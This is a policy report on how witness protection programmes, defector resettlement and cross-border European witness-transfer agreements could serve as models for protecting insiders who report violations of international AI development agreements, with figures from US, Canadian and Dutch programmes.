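# Defector resettlement and witness relocation as models for protecting people who report violations of AI agreements

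## Who might need relocation for reporting an AI violation

Witness relocation means moving a person who has given evidence, often with family, out of reach of the people their evidence harms. Police forces do this for witnesses against organised crime, and international courts do it for witnesses to war crimes. Intelligence services do something similar for defectors, who leave a state's service or territory and give its secrets to another state. The move is usually called resettlement when it is permanent and the host state provides legal residence, housing, income and help with starting a new life.

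Defector resettlement and witness relocation may also be useful for protecting people who report violations of AI agreements. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would restrict the development of advanced AI, and many of these proposals rely on insiders to report violations. Some, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), offer those insiders asylum but give little detail on how it would be provided. In this report, a reporter is an insider who gives a state or a verification body evidence that an AI agreement has been violated. A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement.

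As of December 2026, no verification body exists for AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need research and testing. Predictions about what would happen to people who report AI violations therefore have to draw on other fields.

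Most people who report a violation would never need relocation. They would risk a job, a stock grant or a professional reputation, and a good employment lawyer would help them more than a safe house. A few might risk prison or their lives, and those few could hold the evidence that an agreement most depends on.

### What an agreement would check, and why insiders matter

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what inspectors would look for. An agreement might require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, to disclose how much computing power they used for training, or to stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. To check any of these rules, a verification body has to establish that the state has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and that there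 are no large undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for months.

They propose six layers of checking. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power draw. When they wrote, all three still needed substantial engineering. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These need no new technology, so states could start using them at short notice.

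The people-based layers work because a large violation is hard to commit with only a few accomplices. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

Even these totals probably leave out many people who would notice signs of a violation, such as the crews who build and maintain a data centre, its guards, the suppliers of chips and electricity, and the clerks who pay the invoices. Officials who order or coordinate the violation also know about it.

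The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a one per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports is about 94 per cent. If 20 people know, it is about 18 per cent. The one per cent is invented, and colleagues in a secret project do not decide independently, but a report is still less likely when fewer people know. This is the weak point of relying on people to report. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine the work to a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance, which would reduce both the number who know and the chance that any one of them talks. AI may shrink the group further as it takes over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain as managers, builders and overseers.

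A ban on research would depend on insiders even more than a ban on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, an amount Scher regards as effectively undetectable. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms and, after informally weighing costs and benefits, ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty Scher works from, likewise calls people who provide evidence "a key source of information".

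Secrecy also raises the danger to anyone who reports a violation, because fewer people know about a secret project. Investigators looking for the source of an anonymous report can check everyone in a project of twenty people far more easily than in a project of a thousand. The violations that are hardest to detect by other means are therefore also the ones whose reporters are easiest to identify, and the case for relocation rests mainly on these reporters.

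### How often reporting turns dangerous

Empirical work on people who expose wrongdoing is scarce. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, but none concerns an AI agreement. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields for each case, covering the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the aftermath. Each case typically took them 90 to 180 minutes.

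At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37 per cent) or unjust dismissal (20–30 per cent). Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57 per cent and improved those of 17–30 per cent. The evidence was unclear in some cases, so the lower figure in each range counts all of these as a no and the upper figure counts them as a yes.

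Four of the 30, or 13 per cent, received death threats. John Michael Gavitt had reported on GE Aircraft Engines, Arnold Gundersen on the firm Nuclear Energy Services, Christoph Meili on the Union Bank of Switzerland, and Mukesh Kapila on the United Nations and the Sudanese government. Beri and Baker elsewhere give a range of 13–23 per cent, which would allow for about three more cases in which the evidence is inconclusive.

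The 13 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk facing a typical AI reporter. It is probably too high in one respect, because the lists contain famous cases, and people named in the newspapers attract threats that confidential sources do not. But the sample also leaves out anyone whom an employer or a government silenced before their report got through, which biases the figure downward. Nearly three quarters of the cases are American, so they provide a fair amount of evidence about the risk to an engineer in California but very little about the risk to a scientist in a closed military laboratory. Beri and Baker also suspect that people will have more to lose by reporting violations in AI, since the field is small, the salaries are large and the stakes give wrongdoers more reason to retaliate.

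The experience of criminal witnesses is similar to that of the sample's majority. Kramer, writing from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports in *Protection of Witnesses and Whistle-Blowers* that most witnesses never face a threat to life. They face fear, verbal threats, harassment, damaged property and sometimes assault.

Most of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations concern money, anonymity, staffing, advice and a ban on retaliation by employers. They recommend witness protection for cases that involve threats of violence, and suggest S visas, a US category for foreign informants, for whistleblowers abroad.

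### From anonymity to a new name

Protection comes in degrees, and the usual rule is to apply the mildest measure that will work. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)9 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022) asks for measures in proportion to the threat. From least to most drastic, the options are:

1. Anonymity. The accused organisation never learns who reported. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought it and all four got it, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.
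2. Employment remedies. A court or agency awards lost pay, or orders the employer to stop retaliating. This helps only where an independent court can enforce the order.
3. Security at home. Police fit locks, alarms and cameras, patrol the street, escort the person to court or provide a new telephone number.
4. Temporary relocation. The person stays in a safe house, or with friends or relatives, until the danger passes.
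5. Permanent resettlement. The person settles for good in another region or country, with legal residence and support.
6. Changed identity. The state issues a new legal name, with documents and a personal history to back it up.

Some people resettle under their own names, without taking a new identity. Kramer notes that most countries are too small to resettle people at home, or have regional communities where any newcomer stands out, so they have to send people abroad and need another government's agreement.

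### Three reporters

An engineer who reports that her private AI company hid a training run from inspectors faces mostly financial danger if she is a citizen of the democracy where she works. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57 per cent of it in equity. US whistleblower statutes do not explicitly protect equity. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect it, and to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

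Her legal position might also be weaker than she expects. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) discusses a bill then before the US Congress that would protect people who report serious AI dangers to the appropriate government officials or inside the company, even if the employer had broken no law. A report to an international verification body would seem to fall outside that wording, so states joining an agreement would have to write matching protection into domestic law. She needs anonymity, a lawyer and statutory protection, and she may also need an alarm system if strangers start sending threats.

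Some workers hold visas that depend on their employer. If they are dismissed, they lose their right to stay and, with it, much of their ability to pursue a claim in court. Ganz and Koch propose giving them temporary lawful presence if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. This would give them legal status without relocating them. Their situation is much more serious if they report a programme in their country of origin, because deportation would send them back to the people they had exposed. Relatives still living there might be in danger even if the worker is not deported.

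The third reporter is a scientist in an authoritarian state's secret programme. Almost nothing that protects the other two would help her. Employment law and security at home are no use because the courts and the police answer to the government she would be reporting. Even making contact is hard. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for private communication fail when the user may be on camera or working at a compromised computer. They suggest that the state regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verification body controls, with visits of equal length so that nobody stands out. That might work at a declared company, but a state hiding a whole project has a strong reason to leave its staff off the list, although the body could look for missing names in publication records. If the scientist reports and her government finds out, she is in the position of a defector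 and needs to leave the country, probably with her family, for a host state that will keep her.

There cannot be many people like her. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI. Only some of them would ever join a covert state project. A relocation scheme for people who report AI violations would probably handle only a handful of cases, though each would be difficult.

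### The stages of a relocation

Every relocation goes through the same stages, whether a specialised unit plans it or a government improvises it, as happened with Christoph Meili. In January 1997 Meili, a night guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland in Zurich, found that bank employees were shredding Holocaust-era documents. He saved some and gave them to the city's Jewish community and the police, and he lost his job.

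A decision to relocate someone starts with assessing who might harm the person, how likely that is, and what measures would be enough. The Council of Europe separates the threat (its source, and that source's capability and history of violence) from the risk (how likely the threat is to materialise, and with what consequences), but a decision to move someone needs both. By March, Meili's lawyer was describing death threats from antisemitic groups and special security arrangements in Switzerland, according to JTA's *Swiss guard faces hostility for saving bank documents*. The US Congress's *Private Law 105–1* (1997) also records a hand-delivered note that threatened to kidnap Meili's children and told him to emigrate to the United States or be killed.

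Admission is a programme's decision to take responsibility for a person. The Council of Europe's criteria include the seriousness of the offence and of the threat, the relevance of the evidence, the person's suitability, and the risk to the programme and the surrounding community. Officials should also ask whether other evidence would be enough, so that nobody has to take the risk. The people a programme admits, including family members, are its protected persons, and they normally sign a protection agreement that sets out what each side must do. Kramer holds that protection should remove a fear but never give someone a motive to testify. Proposals for AI agreements depart from that principle when they list asylum among the incentives to report, which gives a person who badly wants to emigrate a reason to invent a violation.

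Movement is the journey, which may be a drive across town or a secret exit from a hostile country. Legal status is the right to remain at the destination. Meili had no programme to apply to, so in July 1997 Congress passed a law granting permanent residence to him, his wife and their two children by name. Few reporters could count on a legislature to do that, and a scientist in hiding would hardly want her name in a public statute.

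A relocated person can keep their name or change it. Meili kept his and became a public speaker, and Swiss journalists regularly checked on the family. Relocation support covers housing, income, schooling, work and psychological care. The Council of Europe wants it to eventually lead to self-sufficiency, which is slow even in friendly surroundings. Meili's job as a guard in a Manhattan high-rise barely paid the bills, according to JTA's *Profile Ex-swiss Bank Guard Loses Limelight; Now Copes with Solitude and Poverty* (2002). A survivors' club later gave the family $5,000 a month for as long as he stayed in college. By the start of 2002, he and his wife had separated and he was living in a rented room.

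Exit is the end of protection. The threat may fade, or the protected person may become independent, break the rules or choose to leave. Some people need protection for life and never exit. Swissinfo's *Christoph Meili returns* reported that Meili went back to Switzerland about twelve years after the affair, saying he felt let down by the United States. A defector's return to the state he or she left is called redefection, and that state's government may not have forgiven the defector.

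## How a national witness protection programme works and what it costs

The US federal Witness Security Program (WITSEC) has relocated witnesses since 1971. Congress created it for witnesses against organised crime, and it now also covers drug, gang and terrorism cases. Three parts of the Justice Department run it. The Office of Enforcement Operations (OEO) decides whom to admit, the US Marshals Service relocates and protects witnesses, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons guards those who are serving sentences.

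A hypothetical witness keeps the books for a drug-trafficking group and agrees to testify against its leaders. She has a husband, a son from an earlier marriage and some unpaid debts.

### How a witness gets in

A federal prosecutor applies on the bookkeeper's behalf. The Department of Justice's *Witness Security*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, limits admission to essential witnesses in specific cases. Before she enters, she should have testified to a grand jury or otherwise committed herself to testifying at trial. An informant who will never be a witness does not qualify, and the agency that uses the informant must protect them.

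In the application, the prosecutor summarises the witness's testimony, the threat to her and any risk she might pose to a new community. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the prosecutor must also list everyone who might threaten her, with addresses and, where possible, photographs. If she is in prison, the list also covers inmates who might threaten her there or after her release. The investigating agency writes a separate report on the danger to her and sends it to its headquarters, which forwards it to OEO with a recommendation.

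The marshals then interview her and explain what the programme can and cannot offer. A psychologist tests her and every other adult in the household, mainly to judge whether they might endanger their new neighbours. Prosecutors review the results, because the law may require them to disclose some of the material to the defence. Prosecutors and investigators may not promise her a place, and the programme will not honour such a promise, even in a plea agreement, unless OEO authorised it.

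*Witness relocation and protection* (2023), section 3521 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, sets the test for admission. The Attorney General, who can delegate the decision, must assess in writing how serious the case is and how much danger the witness would bring to the place she moves to. Other factors include her criminal record, the importance of her testimony, whether someone else could give similar evidence, and whether a milder form of protection would be enough. If the danger to the public outweighs the need for her testimony, the Attorney General must turn her down, even if her own life is in great danger.

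If a witness is in imminent danger, the Department of Justice (DOJ) can protect her before finishing its assessment, but the US Marshals Service must still interview her first. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *United States Marshals Service Administration of the Witness Security Program* (2005) found that in fiscal year 2003 these interviews took nearly twice as long as policy allowed. It found no evidence that the delays had harmed anyone, but the investigating agency has to protect a witness at its own expense until the marshals take over.

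### Family, custody and debts

People who cannot find the bookkeeper might attack her husband or son instead, or use them to trace her. The law therefore allows the department to move immediate family and close associates if her testimony may put them in danger. By 2017 the programme had admitted more than 8,700 witnesses and 9,900 relatives and associates, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Handling of Known or Suspected Terrorists* (2017).

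*Changes Needed in Witness Security Program* (1983), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that poor procedures had let some relocated witnesses avoid legal duties at other people's expense. Congress reformed the programme in 1984, and the U.S. Code now has detailed rules on custody and debt.

The department cannot move the boy if his father has legal custody. If the bookkeeper has custody and a court has granted the father visits, officials must check that the visits can continue. If the visits cannot continue, she has to ask a court to change the order before entering the programme. After the move, the department tells the father in writing that his son is under protection. It pays for visits at a secure location, up to 30 days or 12 visits a year. If she defies the custody order, a court can hold her in contempt and give her up to 60 days to comply. If she still refuses,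 the department must give the father her new name and address and will normally stop her financial support.

Before admission, a witness must pay any debt a court has ordered her to pay, or make satisfactory arrangements to do so. A creditor with a court judgment can later ask the department where she is. If the department refuses, a court appoints a guardian, who learns her new identity and collects the money without revealing that identity to the creditor.

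### The agreement and the move

The bookkeeper and her husband each sign a protection agreement, which the department calls a memorandum of understanding. She promises to testify, commit no crimes, keep her protection secret, meet her legal obligations and tell officials where she lives. The agreement also lists what the department will do for her, and the marshals do not have to provide anything else.

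Only the marshals should know where the witness goes. Even the prosecutor who sponsored her has to contact her through them or the Office of Enforcement Operations, and must request any return for the trial at least ten working days ahead. The marshals guard her around the clock while she is in a dangerous area. In her new community she lives without a permanent bodyguard, under a new name with supporting documents.

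The programme can pay for housing, basic living expenses and medical care at first, and may help with job training. The law does not limit how long the living allowance lasts, but a news report, the Washington Free Beacon's *Justice Department Protected Convicted Child Rapists*, put it at 18 months. Witnesses are meant to become self-supporting, but the auditors found in 2005 that the programme gave them weak help in doing so. The marshals relied on local inspectors to find people work, but the inspectors had many other duties and were not necessarily skilled in employment counselling. Foreign-born participants also had serious trouble getting the immigration papers they needed for certain activities. Anyone who fled to the United States after reporting a violation of an AI agreement could face the same problem.

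### Leaving the programme

The bookkeeper can leave the programme whenever she likes. The department can also remove her if she substantially breaches the agreement or lied to get in. It must first notify her and give its reasons. She can appeal through the department's own procedure, but she cannot ask a court to review the decision.

That procedure failed a prisoner known in court papers as J.S., whose case prompted the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Termination and Appeals Notice to Witness Security Inmate Participants* (2014). When J.S. joined in 2007, he signed an agreement that did not explain how he could contest an alleged breach. In March 2010 OEO told him that he had contacted unauthorised people, but did not say whom. J.S. wrote to ask for details, but OEO says it never received the letter. OEO treated a later letter as his appeal and rejected it, partly because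 he had not addressed the allegations, which it had not described to him until that rejection.

A federal appeals court held in 2013 that it could not review the removal, but two of the judges asked for the opinion to be sent to the Inspector General. The Inspector General concluded that OEO had broken the law on both the agreement and the notice. By then OEO had rewritten its agreements and started giving specific reasons.

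People who leave the programme keep some protection. The marshals will still guard the bookkeeper in court when she testifies in the original case. If she later faces immediate danger because of her past cooperation, through no fault of her own, the department will consider helping her again, though its manual calls full reinstatement "exceedingly rare".

### What the safety record covers

The U.S. Marshals Service says it has protected about 19,250 people since 1971, including family members. Most of them joined long ago. The 2005 audit gave a total of 17,108 for the 2003 fiscal year, and the Service's *Witness Security* (2024) gave about 19,100. The total therefore grew by roughly 95 people a year, compared with an average of more than 500 a year before 2003. The comparison is rough, because officials told the auditors in 2017 that nobody knew the true total.

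The programme's best-known claim, made in a U.S. Marshals Service fact sheet (2011), is that no participant "following program guidelines" has been harmed while under its "active protection". This excludes anyone who had left the programme and anyone who broke its rules, for example by phoning an old friend who gave away the address.

The second condition excludes many people. In May 2012 the marshals had only about 700 active participants, less than 4 per cent of everyone the programme had admitted by then. The claim also does not cover witnesses in prison, whom a different agency guards, and it probably does not count the psychological harm that relocation can cause. Even for the people it does cover, the claim is hard to check, because in 2005 auditors could not get reliable data from the marshals' information system on how many participants had died.

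The record is still encouraging for someone willing to follow the rules. In a survey for the 2005 audit, 153 of 168 respondents said the security measures for them and their families were adequate, and 133 said they would still have joined knowing what they now knew. These figures may be too favourable, since the marshals chose the 300 people who received the survey and many of those people did not reply.

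### What the auditors found

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General has audited the programme repeatedly since 1993. Its 2002 report, *The Federal Witness Security Program*, examined admissions and the results of protected witnesses' testimony. The auditors found that OEO had followed the law in admitting witnesses but had exaggerated the results. It had reported 920 convictions, which was 228 too many, and 1,607 indictments, which was 746 too many. The Criminal Division, which includes OEO, agreed to improve its data but told the auditors that indictments and convictions were the wrong way to measure the programme's success.

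The 2005 audit examined how the marshals protected people and handled money. The auditors confirmed one security breach caused by the marshals, who had moved two participants to the same city, where they recognised each other in a convenience store. Neither was harmed, but one had to move again. Other people had complained of breaches, but the case files were in too poor a condition for the auditors to tell whether the complaints were true.

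Inspectors often made payments of up to $10,000 before getting authorisation. At the start of the audit, 68 per cent of full-time staff's secrecy agreements lacked a required second signature. The auditors also worried that staff numbers had fallen from 224 to 173 in eight years while the "witness population" grew from 15,229 to 17,108. That comparison may overstate the pressure on staff, because the population figure appears to include everyone the programme had ever admitted. The audit led to 21 recommendations. Two earlier recommendations from 1993, about money and record-keeping, were still open.

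Later audits looked at the danger that protected people might pose to the public. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Department of Justice's Handling of Known or Suspected Terrorists* (2013) found that the marshals had been giving new names to known or suspected terrorists without telling the FBI centre that maintains the US terrorist watchlist. Some people on the No Fly list took commercial flights with programme officials' approval. A senior marshal told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2013 that the programme had long succeeded by compartmentalising information, but had failed to update its procedures as its cases changed.

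The Inspector General made 16 recommendations, and the department said it had carried out 15 by March 2013. It also said no witness linked to terrorism had committed a terrorist act after joining. The 2017 follow-up found that the new procedures were only partly working. One former participant had used both an old and a new identity for years after removal from the programme, and had collected benefits under both. In another case, the marshals asked OEO four times in nine months to remove a participant accused of sexually assaulting five people, including three minors. The department replied that it could remove the person only once there was evidence of a substantial breach. It accepted all eight new recommendations.

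The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2015) found similar problems with sex offenders. When that audit began in July 2013, the department did not know how many it had admitted. It later identified 58, including 38 convicted after leaving the programme. Thousands of people had left with new legal names, and the police lacked some of the information they needed about them. The department finalised policies on relocating sex offenders in September 2014.

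### What protection costs

Published figures are incomplete. The 2002 audit reported that the marshals budgeted about $27.5 million to protect witnesses in fiscal year 2000, and the 2005 audit reported that they spent $59.7 million in fiscal year 2003. The two figures may not cover the same costs. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Prisons Witness Security Program* (2008) reported about 500 protected witnesses in federal prisons, which had no separate budget for them.

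Canada has a much smaller programme but publishes more recent figures. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, runs the programme, and its *Annual report of the federal Witness Protection Program 2024-2025* (2025) covers the year to March 2025.

| Programme | Period | People | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Marshals Service | 2000 fiscal year | No figure | $27.5 million (budget) |
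| US Marshals Service | 2003 fiscal year | 17,108 ever admitted | $59.7 million |
| US Bureau of Prisons | 2008 | About 500 protected prisoners | No separate budget |
| US Marshals Service | May 2012 | About 700 active | No figure |
| Canada (RCMP) | 2024–25 | 6 admitted, 10 left | C$18.4 million |

None of these rows gives a reliable cost per protected person. If the marshals had as many active participants in 2003 as in 2012, they spent about $85,000 on each, but the number of participants may well have been different. That estimate leaves out spending by the prisons, OEO and the agencies that protect witnesses before admission. For Canada, dividing the total by the six new admissions gives about C$3.1 million each. This greatly overstates the cost per person, because much of the money presumably went on people admitted in earlier years. The RCMP does not say how many of those people it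 still protects. The Canadian total also excludes spending by other police forces, some of which have their own programmes.

Staff pay and benefits made up 73 per cent of Canada's spending on its witness protection programme, while the category called "witness protection expenses" came to C$328,171, less than 2 per cent. Most of the money therefore goes to keeping trained staff available. A programme for people who report violations of AI agreements would have to pay such staff even if it had only a handful of cases.

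Canada's RCMP assessed 16 cases during the year and admitted six people. The other ten refused every form of protection. The RCMP does not give their individual reasons, but says that people may be unwilling to relocate or accept the other obligations. Of the ten people who left the programme that year, five left voluntarily and five were removed. The RCMP reported that nobody had injured or killed a protected person that year.

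### How well this would fit an AI reporter

The bookkeeper suits the US programme because one government can prosecute her former employers, pay her rent and issue her new documents. It can also move her thousands of miles without asking another country, which most European states cannot do. The scientist who exposes an authoritarian state's secret AI project would be a much harder case.

The scientist's first problem would be qualifying for the US programme, which protects witnesses in official proceedings about serious offences. A foreign government's violation of an AI agreement might not be an offence under US law. She might also never testify, since a verification body could use her information to decide where to send inspectors and keep her name secret. Under the current rules she would probably count as an informant, and the programme would not accept her. But the rules already cover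 certain civil and administrative proceedings, so Congress could perhaps extend them to hearings held under an AI agreement.

The vetting would also need to change. Many protected witnesses took part in the crimes they describe, so officials look closely at their criminal records and the danger they might pose to neighbours. When a congressman asked in 2013 how many participants were dangerous criminals and how many were bystanders, a Justice Department official gave no number. The scientist would probably pass these checks easily. Officials would worry more that a foreign intelligence service had sent her, or that she had invented the violation to emigrate. Criminal record checks and psychological tests would reveal little about either.

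The danger to the scientist could also last longer. A trafficking group may lose its power to retaliate once its leaders are in prison, but a government that stays in power can keep looking for her, and its intelligence service may have biometric records that could identify her under a new name. The US programme expects people to become self-sufficient and normally ends their financial support when they do, but she might still need active protection decades later.

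Canada's law is a closer match. It covers people who help federal security and defence organisations as well as witnesses in criminal cases, and investigators don't help decide whom to admit. The programme also accepts requests from international criminal courts and trusted foreign police agencies, and one of the 16 cases in 2024–25 came from an international law enforcement agency. An AI verification body is neither a court nor a police force, so Canada might have to change its rules before the body could directly refer someone who reports a violation.

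## How European states protect witnesses and move them across borders

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has far fewer places to hide a witness than the United States. The Baltic Assembly, which brings together members of the Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian parliaments, warned in its 1997 *Resolution on Enhancing the Protection of Participants in a Criminal Procedure* that their countries' small size often made protection harder. It urged the three governments to cooperate, and in 2000 they agreed to take in each other's witnesses.

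Larger countries also send witnesses abroad. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, but its most endangered witnesses usually leave the country.

### Three national programmes

The Netherlands has two systems for protecting people under threat. Its witness protection programme tries to make people impossible to find, usually by moving them abroad under a new identity. The other system protects people who can still be found, with measures such as cameras, panic buttons and police patrols. *Bewaken en beveiligen* (2023), a report by the independent Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), describes both systems.

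The witness protection programme takes threatened witnesses, including crown witnesses (suspects or convicts who testify in return for a lighter sentence). It can also admit people who have helped investigators or prosecutors in other ways, if their help has put them in urgent danger. It is therefore more open than the US programme, which excludes informants who will never testify. Someone who reported a violation of an AI agreement would still need to be helping a criminal investigation to qualify.

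A police team assesses the threat, and the board that heads the prosecution service decides whom to admit. Different prosecutors arrange the protection and negotiate the testimony. Each protected person signs a contract, and the board normally reviews the case every two years. The rules count anyone with a close relationship to the witness as family. In practice, a crown witness's partner and children normally enter the programme, while parents and siblings go into the other system and can still be found.

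In Italy, a Central Commission decides on protective measures and a Central Protection Service carries them out. *Relazione al Parlamento sulle speciali misure di protezione*, a government report to Parliament, focuses on these two bodies. Italy distinguishes "collaborators", who come from criminal groups, from "witnesses", who do not, and has had a separate law for witnesses since 2018. An AI engineer might fit either description, depending on whether she had worked on the violation or only noticed it.

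Estonia's *Witness Protection Law* (2018) covers a witness's family members and close relatives. It also covers people whom the Estonian authorities agree to protect for a foreign authority or an international organisation. An AI verification body might therefore be able to arrange protection with Estonia without finding another state to sponsor the request.

### Standards that states can ignore

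Europe's common standards on witness protection are mostly advisory. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted *Recommendation Rec(2005)9* in 2005. It replaced the text in 2022, partly because social media and biometric technology had made protected people easier to identify.

In its new recommendation, the Council of Europe asks states to help relocate witnesses abroad when no other solution exists, and to agree on common principles for funding and immigration. It also says the staff who protect a witness should have no part in investigating or preparing the case. It asks states to help protect witnesses who cooperate with international courts and fact-finding bodies, which could be useful to an AI verification body. But the recommendation is not binding, so a government can disregard it without breaking a treaty.

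The EU has considered a binding law on witness protection but still had none in 2022. In 1995 and 1996 its member governments passed resolutions calling for witness protection and for measures to encourage criminals to cooperate. The European Commission's *Feasibility of EU legislation in the area of protection of witnesses* (2007) then examined whether to propose a law. A 2013 European Parliament briefing says the EU put the idea on hold after the Commission assessed its likely impact. Parliament had asked for legislation again in 2011, as part of a long resolution on organised crime. In its reply, the European Commission (2012) noted that some of the resolution's requests could be expensive.

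### How a witness moves from one state to another

European states have no shared law on witness protection, so groups of them have made their own agreements. The Baltic governments signed their *Agreement on Co-operation in Protection of Witnesses and Victims* in March 2000. In 2012 the Salzburg Forum, a group of Central and South-East European interior ministries, produced an *Agreement on the Cooperation in the Area of Witness Protection*, which draws on best-practice models from Europol, the EU's police agency. Any EU or Schengen state can join the Salzburg Forum agreement. The Government of Slovenia (2025), which keeps the official record, listed 12 parties in March 2025, including the three Baltic states.

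A transfer starts with a written request. Under the Baltic agreement, an official delivers it in person or by courier. The request gives the witness's name, profession and languages, describes the criminal case and the threat, and suggests where the witness should live and for how long. The Salzburg Forum agreement requires the sending state to give the host all the information it needs to decide. The witness must already be in the sending state's protection programme or, in an emergency, be likely to enter it. A verification body without its own programme could not meet this condition, so a state would have to admit the reporter to its programme first.

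The host state then decides whether to accept the witness. A Baltic government has 30 days to review a request and can refuse without giving a reason. Under the Salzburg agreement, the host may not reassess the sending state's reasons for admitting the witness to its programme, but it can refuse or set conditions if it thinks the transfer might harm its security, public order or "state's interests". That wording is broad enough to cover fear of a dispute with a powerful country. A reporter could therefore qualify for protection but find no state willing to take them.

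If the host accepts, the two states settle the details. The Salzburg agreement requires a separate document for each case, which the states should amend or replace if the protected person's situation changes significantly.

Crossing a border can create a record of a protected witness's movements. In 2005 the Baltic governments signed a *Protocol to the Agreement on Cooperation in Protection of Witnesses and Victims*, which would let escorted witnesses cross without identity checks or an entry in border databases. The protection service would tell the border authority when and where the group would cross, the number of people and the vehicle. It would name the officer in charge but not the witness. Latvia's official legal database lists the protocol as not yet in force. The three countries may have less need for it now, because they joined the Schengen area in 2007 and ended routine checks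 at the borders between them.

Once the witness arrives, a Baltic host state provides residence papers, housing and work, and changes the person's identity if necessary. Under the Salzburg agreement, the witness stays in the sending state's programme, while the host state's law governs the help given in the host state. The agreement has no rule on new identities for witnesses, so the two states would have to settle that in the document for each case.

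Under both agreements, the sending state pays for the witness's needs and the host state pays its own staff. Those needs include living costs under the Salzburg agreement, and transport, medical insurance and any change of identity under the Baltic one. Staff could be the larger cost, as they are in Canada's programme. A verification body that offered to cover only a reporter's rent and living expenses might therefore leave the host to pay most of the total.

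A Baltic state hosting a relocated witness can deport them for breaking its laws or the conditions of protection. Under the Salzburg agreement, a host can stop helping for "serious reasons" after notifying the sending state, which must then take the witness back. This works for an ordinary witness because the sending state wanted to protect them. A scientist who had exposed her own government's AI project could not safely go home, and a verification body would have no territory where it could take her in. Any agreement to protect people who report AI violations would therefore need to name a second host in advance.

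States can withdraw from either agreement with six months' notice. If a state withdraws from the Salzburg agreement, the arrangements for existing cases stay in force until both states agree to end them, taking full account of the protected person's safety. The Baltic agreement has no equivalent clause. Someone who reports a violation might need protection for decades, under several governments, so the Salzburg clause would be worth copying.

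### The Marengo killings

Hiding a witness does not protect the people who stay behind. In January 2017 a Dutchman known as Nabil B. offered to testify against a criminal group he had worked with, which prosecutors linked to a series of murders. His evidence became part of the Marengo trial. By July 2021, killers had shot his brother, his lawyer and his confidant. The Dutch Safety Board examined how the authorities had protected the three victims, but it did not investigate the murders.

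Nabil B. had warned prosecutors that if the group could not reach him, it would go after a brother. At a meeting in February 2017, prosecutors told some of his relatives that no crown witness's family in the Netherlands had ever been in mortal danger. His brother Reduan, the most worried relative there, asked whether the family would be safer with or without a deal. The prosecutors replied that they were the wrong people to judge, because they also wanted Nabil's testimony.

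For most of 2017 the family had no protection. Prosecutors were trying to keep the negotiations secret and believed criminals had a contact inside the police. They feared that visible security, or even an entry in a police database, would reveal that Nabil B. was talking. The prosecutors faced a real dilemma, but their approach depended on the group not already knowing, and they had reason to think the group was suspicious.

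In August 2017 the police witness protection team rated the threat to the family as serious and its likelihood as high. The team did not send this analysis to the regional prosecutors responsible for the relatives' safety, although officials passed on some of it orally. Some relatives received protection in early 2018. In February Nabil B.'s lawyers suggested delaying the announcement of the deal because nobody in the family had firm arrangements yet.

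Prosecutors announced the deal on 23 March 2018. Six days later, a gunman shot Reduan dead at his business in Amsterdam. The police had arranged a priority response to emergency calls from his home and workplace, but had taken no other concrete measures to protect him. He was due to discuss his safety with them the day after the shooting. Officials had agreed to put a camera on the road to his premises, but had not yet installed it.

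The lawyer, Derk Wiersum, had more protection, including security measures at his house and police patrols. Officials had at first assumed that criminals would not target lawyers, because a client could simply replace them. Wiersum was murdered in September 2019. Police systems had contained information about what turned out to be preparations for the murder, but the officials responsible for his security could not see it.

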